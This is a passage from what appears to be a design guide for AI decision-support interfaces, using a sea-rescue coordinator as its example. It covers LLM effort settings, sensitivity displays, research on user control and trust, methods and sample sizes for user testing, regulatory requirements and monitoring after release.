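Language models now come with their own trade-off control, which sets how much work the model does before and during its answer. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, lists five levels from low to max. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, starting at none, depending on the model. It suggests low for customer support, for example, and high for complex debugging. Some of its models also have a "pro" mode that does more work at any level.

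A coordinator can't tell from the names how long an answer will take or how much better it will be. Anthropic describes effort as a signal to the model, not a strict budget, and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* calls its levels relative guidelines, so response times at the same level can vary widely between questions. The highest level may not be worth the wait. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 is slower and more expensive at max than one level down, often for only a small gain.

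Lower effort can also change what a model does, as well as how long it thinks. With long agent instructions, Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. In a rescue, the skipped check could be the ferry's wind report. A designer should therefore measure each level on questions from the actual job and label it with the results, which might look like this:

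> QUICK: usually about 5 seconds, right on 82 of our 100 test questions
>
> CAREFUL: usually about a minute, right on 90 of 100

Most users will never change the setting, so the default matters more than the choice of other levels. Defaults vary between models, and the differences are easy to miss. Most Claude models default to high, but Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a service that upgraded from Opus 5 without specifying a level would drop from high to medium without anyone deciding to. An earlier OpenAI change was larger. Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type* lists the default as medium for models before GPT-5.1 and as none, which switches reasoning off, for GPT-5.1 itself. Among the Gemini models that Google Cloud lists, defaults range from minimal to high. Developers should set the level explicitly and show it to the user. The menu in Anthropic's own app, for example,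 marks the recommended level as "Default", according to the company's guidance for users.

A model update can also make an existing label wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking at each level than Sonnet 5 did, and Anthropic advises developers to test the levels again. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* similarly advises anyone moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to compare their current level with the one below. GPT-6 Astra no longer accepts the level "none". A label such as "About 5 seconds" may therefore be false after an upgrade. The software should store the model's version with each measured label and, when the version changes, remove the figures until someone has measured them again.

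Changing a setting may even have no effect. Vercel's gateway, which passes requests to models from several companies, has a shared effort setting. For Gemini 3 models, it maps low to low and every other level to high, so a user who switched from high to medium to save time would wait just as long. Developers can catch this by sending the same questions at each level and comparing the response times and the amount of reasoning.

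### Showing how the answer varies across settings

Users also need to know which settings are worth their attention. A sensitivity display shows how the result changes across plausible settings, so the coordinator doesn't have to try them one by one.

In a multiverse analysis, statisticians run every combination of reasonable analysis choices and report all the results. There are often thousands of combinations, which can take days to run. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2023) presents a tool that shows partial results during the run. It estimates how strongly each choice affects the outcome, with confidence intervals, and lets the analyst stop early to fix a mistake. On average, running 20% of the combinations was enough to estimate these effects accurately. One of the paper's methods takes the options in turn, so that each appears early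 in the run.

The rescue needs far fewer combinations. The 1,000 drift tracks could cover five wind forecasts, each with and without a lifejacket, at 100 tracks per combination. This takes no more computing than before. Suppose the shares of tracks ending in the north are:

| | Wind A | Wind B | Wind C | Wind D | Wind E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifejacket | 78% | 70% | 64% | 52% | 36% |
| No lifejacket | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% | 41% |

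Averaged over the two rows, the result varies by about 30 percentage points with the wind forecast, from 68% to 38%. Averaged over the five forecasts, it varies by about 9 points with the lifejacket. The coordinator should therefore ask about the wind first. If a ship's report rules out forecasts D and E, the north leads in every remaining combination, although with 100 tracks each, figures near 50% don't reliably show which area leads. During the rescue, one line would be enough: "North leads in 7 of 10 combinations. The wind matters most." The 7 of 10 is not a 70% chance, because the combinations are not equally likely.

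A coordinator who already favours the south could also use the table to justify that preference. They could select wind E and a lifejacket, which would put 64% of the forecast tracks in the south. Liu and colleagues describe the scientific equivalent, p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives the result they wanted. This raises the rate of false findings even if each analysis is defensible by itself.

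A coordinator who reruns a forecast several times may get the answer they want by chance, even when the settings make no difference. Suppose each track has a 50% chance of falling in the south and each rerun draws 100 new tracks. The chance that at least 55% fall in the south is about 18% for a single rerun, but about 64% for at least one of five. The software can prevent this by using the same random numbers every time, so that the result changes only when a setting does. It should also keep the original forecast on screen beside the adjusted one, list every combination of settings the coordinator has tried, and offer a quick way to record the source of a change, such as "no lifejacket: caller".

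### How control affects people's use of advice

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 points on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points and 73% of those who could overrule half of the predictions.

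In a second study with 816 people, more people chose the model when they could adjust it, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. The share who chose it was 47% with no adjustment, and 71%, 71% and 68% with adjustments of up to 10, 5 and 2 points, respectively. People in all three adjustment groups used only about half to two-thirds of the amount allowed.

In the third study, 818 people made two rounds of predictions and chose their method for the second after seeing how well they had done in the first. Those who chose to make limited adjustments to the model's predictions were off by 17.9 points on average, against 20.3 for those who chose to adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own predictions. Self-selection doesn't fully explain this, because people randomly offered the limited option also did better than people offered the free one. The model alone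 was off by 18.2 points, so the adjustments added almost nothing, and control helped because it led people to use a model that predicted better than they did.

That is a useful result for a tool that people wrongly reject, but it doesn't show that control helps them tell good advice from bad. People accepted the model almost as readily when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 points as when they could adjust them by 10, so a designer could use a nearly meaningless control to make people follow a poor model. With a 2-point limit, the coordinator could change 58% north to 56%, which would never change the search area. Dietvorst and colleagues note that tight limits may not help when people have important information the algorithm lacks. The coordinator often does, so they should be able to correct the inputs and overrule the forecast.

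However, asking users to correct a system's mistakes can worsen their view of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people review a simulated face detector that was right on 80% of images throughout. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. The abstract also reports lower trust and lower perceived accuracy, but in this experiment the difference in trust was not statistically significant and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline.

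The researchers then ran two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, on software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could edit the list of words behind each classification. This made no detectable difference to trust or perceived accuracy. All groups thought the system was improving, though its accuracy again stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an obvious error draws attention to the system's faults, while choosing the most relevant words feels more like shaping how it works. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the tasks differed in other ways.

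The experiments also show that people can easily believe they have control when they don't. In the face experiment, half the participants heard that the system would learn from their feedback, and a 45-second pause between rounds supposedly gave it time to update. The system never updated, but these participants still rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" 4.71 out of 7 on average. Designers therefore can't rely on users to notice a control that does nothing. Each change should produce a visible before and after, such as "Lifejacket changed to NO: north 60% → 51%", or a plain "no change to the forecast". If the software only saves a correction for engineers to review later, designers should explain that on the screen.

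### Control in plain language

The coordinator could type or say what they want instead of looking for the right button, and a language model would translate the request into settings.

The closest evidence is about asking questions of data. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 134 industrial managers completed three increasingly complex tasks with simulated factory data. Half used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the other half used a dashboard with charts and filters.

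| Task | Average time, chatbot | Average time, dashboard | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot was clearly faster only on the easiest task. The differences on the other two could be due to chance. People found the chatbot less mentally demanding, though this advantage also shrank by more than half between the first task and the last. They were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone. Figliè and colleagues suggest that harder tasks require people to compare several pieces of information, which is easier when everything stays visible. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users may have caught up as they learned where things were. A newer model might also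 do better on the hardest task.

The researchers recommend combining the two, and this suits the coordinator. Plain language is convenient for a request that would otherwise take several steps, but it can be ambiguous. "Search more carefully" could mean checking more photo alerts, running more tracks or raising the language model's effort. The software should therefore show its interpretation before it changes anything. If the coordinator types "she has no lifejacket, and check the photos more carefully", the screen could read:

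> Lifejacket: yes → NO
>
> Photo check: quick (7 minutes) → THOROUGH (32 minutes)
>
> Wind: no change (06:00 forecast)
>
> [Apply] [Edit]

The coordinator may notice here that they can't spare 32 minutes, which they couldn't have known from the words "more carefully". When they press Apply, the ordinary controls should update to match, so anyone who takes over the rescue can see the current settings without reading through the conversation.

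## Testing the interface before and after release

A service that wanted to use the rescue screens described above should start with cheap tests and move to more realistic ones as the design settles:

1. In a walkthrough, a few coordinators go through a past rescue screen by screen, explaining what they think each item means and what they would do next. The screens should include awkward states, such as a stalled run or a forecast that has reversed.
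2. In a simulation, coordinators handle invented rescues against the clock. The designers plant errors in the advice and reproduce the real system's delays.
3. In a trial, coordinators use the system in real rescues, and chance decides which version of the interface they see.
4. In a monitored release, everyone uses the system while the service keeps checking how they use it.

A walkthrough can reveal that coordinators misread "58% north" as the chance that the person is there. A simulation is needed to test whether they would notice old wind data while talking on the phone, and only real use shows what they do when a life is at stake.

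During the walkthroughs, the service can also run the system alongside real rescues without showing anyone its advice. This shows how often the advice is wrong, late or reversed, and the simulation needs those rates. The National Academies committee also recommends testing conditions at or beyond the AI's limits, such as a current missing from the drift model. Measures it mentions include how long people take to recover when the automation fails.

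### Measuring awareness and workload

A simulation shows whether coordinators chose the right area. To find out what they knew when they chose, researchers can use Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique. They pause the exercise at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask questions with known answers. For the rescue, they might ask "How old is the wind data?", "Does the ferry's report agree with the forecast?" and "Where will the person be when the helicopter arrives?" Each question tests one of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

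A pause also gives people time to think and interrupts the delays that the designers want to study. The situation present assessment method avoids both problems by asking questions while the exercise continues. A researcher playing the helicopter crew asks over the radio, "How old is your wind?", and records both the answer and how long it takes. This method suits a time-critical interface better, but the question may draw attention to the wind data, so some exercises should contain no questions.

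The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. In the original version, they also go through the 15 possible pairs of these items and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times it was picked.

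Suppose a coordinator rates mental demand 70, physical demand 10, time pressure 85, effort 65, frustration 50 and poor performance 40. The simple average is 53. With weights of 4, 0, 5, 2, 1 and 3, in the same order, the weighted average is 67. Researchers often use the simple average, but the low physical demand of a desk job pulls it down, which can hide severe time pressure. For a slow system, they should report the time-pressure rating separately.

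### Why understanding does not predict decisions

Coordinators could answer every question correctly and still send the helicopter to the wrong area. Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, examined the difference between judging information and acting on it by showing people charts of five options with different probabilities and payoffs. One group judged which option was best for someone else, such as a sports team's owner, and the other chose as if the decision were theirs.

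The first experiment, with 300 people, found no clear difference, perhaps because many scores were already perfect. In a harder version with 301 people, those making decisions did somewhat better. An earlier study of house purchases had found the opposite. Oral and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a designer who tested only judgement would have picked the wrong chart for decisions, because quantile dotplots produced the best probability judgements but interval and density plots produced the best decisions.

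Many evaluations nevertheless leave out the decision. In a review that Oral and colleagues cite, only 6% of quantitative evaluations of visualisation tools for decision support included a decision. Research on AI explanations has often asked people to predict the AI's answer instead. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns against relying on such tasks or on people's opinions of a system. It cites a study by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse. Questions about understanding can help explain a bad result, but the test itself has to include a choice of search area.

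### Planting wrong, late and changed advice

Coordinators learn how far to rely on a system partly from how often it fails. If half the advice in a simulation is wrong, as in the hotel-review experiment, they may become more suspicious than they would be on the job. An interface that encourages them to reject advice will then look better than it is. If the advice is always right, the simulation can't detect over-reliance.

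Tests also need to include delays and reversals at realistic rates. Without them, tests won't show what coordinators do when the panel is still empty at the deadline, or how well the notice to turn back works when a forecast reverses after launch.

Suppose the silent run shows that advice is wrong in 20 of 100 rescues, late in 10 and reversed after launch in 4. A set of 100 exercises should have the same rates and similar causes. Some of the errors should come from old wind data, which a coordinator could catch, and others from causes that the screen would not reveal. If coordinators could detect every planted error, the test would exaggerate how much a better interface can help.

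Combinations of failures are rarer still. If lateness and error are unrelated, only 2 of the 100 exercises will have advice that is both late and wrong. Designers can test these combinations in an extra session with more failures than usual, but they should report its results separately because people may behave differently when failures are more common.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose coordinators accept 40% of wrong advice with the current interface, and the designers hope a new one will reduce this to 30%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. If every decision came from a different person, each group would need

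[ 1.96 √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) ]² / (0.40 − 0.30)²

or about 356 decisions about wrong advice. The 0.35 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The difference is squared in the last term, so detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many decisions.

In practice, each person makes many decisions, and these are correlated because some people are more trusting than others. If that correlation is 0.2 and each person makes 20 decisions, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8, to about 1,709 per group, which takes 86 people.

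The table shows how the number changes, and how many exercises each person must complete to meet enough wrong advice.

| Decisions about wrong advice per person | People per group | Exercises each if 20% of advice is wrong | Exercises each if 5% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 129 | 25 | 100 |
| 20 | 86 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 | 75 | 500 | 2,000 |

Adding exercises soon stops helping, because each group needs at least 72 people however many exercises each person does. At five minutes each, 100 exercises take more than eight hours. A more accurate system needs a longer trial. Reversals are a bigger problem than errors because, with only 4 reversals per person, detecting the same 10-point change in how people respond to them would take 143 people per group.

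Few rescue services can spare 172 coordinators for a test. A service with 30, divided into two groups of 15, could reliably detect only a fall as large as 40% to about 17%. It would do better to have everyone use both interfaces, with half starting on each, because differences between people then largely cancel out. If each person sees 10 pieces of wrong advice with each interface, the service needs about 29 people in total. This assumes that the new interface helps everyone about equally and that habits learned with one interface don't carry over to the other. Holding the sessions a few weeks apart would reduce any carryover.

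The trial must also measure how often people accept right advice. Otherwise, an interface that made coordinators reject everything would win.

### How trust changes over a series of answers

The position of a planted error in the sequence can affect the results too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people played either a military operator or a social media moderator. Each saw a simulated classifier label 14 images. Most saw it raise one false alarm, which was mild or severe and came first, last or somewhere in between. The others saw no errors. Everyone then rated their trust in the classifier out of 5.

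Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors do the most harm in high-stakes settings, because the differences were statistically significant only among people playing military operators. But their overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting, alone or combined with the other factors, so results may not really differ between the two settings. The combined effect of severity and timing was also not significant when they left out the people who saw no errors.

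Participants rated their trust right after the last image, so the latest error was freshest in memory. The study didn't measure whether they would have followed the classifier's next answer. Freel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

Testers should vary the position of errors and ask about trust at several points. Otherwise, an interface may score worse only because its session happened to end with a severe error. Similarly, a demonstration that always ends with a success could make a system seem more trustworthy than it is, a form of manipulation that Freel and colleagues warn about.

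Time pressure early in a session may lower people's self-confidence. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 30 computing students played Pac-Man alone and then advised an AI agent that was playing it. In one five-minute round, they had five seconds to answer each of the agent's requests, and in another they had as long as they liked. Of the 15 who had the time limit first, 8 agreed that their self-confidence had fallen, compared with none of the 15 who started without it.

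The share of students who said they trusted the AI rose from 20% to 70%, with similar final levels in both groups. But the first questionnaire asked about AI agents in general and the second asked about this one, so the change of question may explain part of the increase. The confidence result is more interesting, although it comes from one question put to a few students. It is still a good reason to let coordinators practise without a clock before the timed exercises, since this takes little effort.

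### Evidence from real use

The best way to find out whether a system helps is to measure outcomes for the people it is meant to serve. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but they are so rare that even in a trial of this size the difference could be due to chance.

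Designers also can't tell from the trial which part of the interface helped. The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists, gave them a risk score and marked suspicious areas. The improvement could have come from any of these or from the combination. To find out whether the marks help, researchers would have to show them to some radiologists and hide them from others while keeping the rest of the system the same.

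Longer use can also affect how well people work without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain some of this. But a one-day test could not have revealed such an effect, and a rescue coordinator who has lost practice will struggle when the simulation crashes. A rescue service should therefore include some exercises without AI every few months.

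There is less published field evidence on AI advice in aviation than in medicine. The National Academies committee contrasts the eye-disease system that failed in Thai clinics with successful clinical tools whose developers exchanged ideas with users throughout development.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on transparency and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that help the organisation using the system interpret its output. These must cover the system's accuracy and the conditions in which it may fail. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, watch for their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained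 people and to monitor the system in use.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes AI for dispatching emergency services, so the December 2027 date could apply to a rescue system.

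Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities, which include many coastguards, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Article 50, a separate transparency rule, covers matters such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

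An engineer can check whether a stop button works, but checking whether people interpret the output correctly requires a test with users. The planted-error simulation is therefore useful evidence for assessing compliance with Article 14, though the article doesn't prescribe a particular test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its non-binding guidance (current version dated 29 January 2026), explains which software for health professionals is exempt. One condition is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail this condition because users are unlikely to have time for the review. For example, it would actively regulate a program that predicts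 heart attacks in the next 24 hours, but not necessarily one that predicts long-term risk from the same data.

For developers seeking the exemption, the guidance recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, its method and how well it performed in validation. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data and put the most relevant information first. The FDA says developers may need usability testing to show that professionals can review the basis for the advice. Adding a longer explanation won't exempt an urgent tool from regulation, because professionals have too little time to read it.

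Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, divides AI into levels. Level 1 assists people, and Level 2 cooperates with them and may act automatically under their oversight. EASA's March 2024 concept paper asks developers to decide when an explanation should appear, given the urgency of the situation, and to indicate how reliable each output is. In 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that these cover human factors for both levels, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

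### What to monitor after release

Outcomes matter most, but they change too slowly to serve as the only warning. Suppose a service handles 100 rescues in each six-month period. The AI is right in 80 of them both times, and the service records the following (all figures are illustrative):

| Sign | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence advice accepted | 67 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
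| Low-confidence advice accepted | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Typical time from advice to decision | 40 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Overrides that were right | 10 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
| Final decisions that were right | 85 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

The fall from 85 to 81 right decisions could easily be chance, but the rise in acceptance of low-confidence advice, from 60% to 90%, is much less likely to be. Coordinators seem to have stopped treating low confidence as a reason to check. The service can detect this from acceptance rates, without waiting for more deaths.

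A rise in how often coordinators follow low-confidence advice would be harmless if that advice had become more accurate, so the service also needs to check accuracy at each confidence level. Faster decisions may mean that coordinators have become more skilled or that they have stopped reading the screen. If they still open the ferry's wind report before deciding, skill is the more likely explanation. The service should also count the decisions coordinators make before any advice arrives, because rewording the advice cannot improve those.

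Comparing right and wrong overrides shows whether people improve on the system's decisions. In the first period, 10 overrides were right and 5 were wrong, a net gain of five correct decisions. The net gain in the second period was only one, so a fall in the number of overrides is not in itself a success. Recording the reason for each override can reveal faults in the model. If several coordinators override the forecast because of the same local current, engineers should add that current to the simulation.

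A rescue service usually learns where the person was, but other organisations may never find out whether an override was right. A loan officer who rejects an applicant against the AI's advice won't learn whether that applicant would have repaid. Reviewing only overrides would also miss wrong advice that everyone accepted, so reviewers should examine a random sample of accepted advice too.

The service should decide in advance which changes will trigger an investigation. Monthly checks need wider limits than a single check, for the same reason a running forecast does. The service should start a new baseline after each software update, since an average across two versions could hide a problem with the newer one. The National Academies committee recommends testing with users before every update, especially one that changes what they see or how the system behaves. For a small change, a few coordinators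 could repeat the exercises most likely to expose a problem, including one in which the forecast reverses just before the helicopter's last chance to turn.
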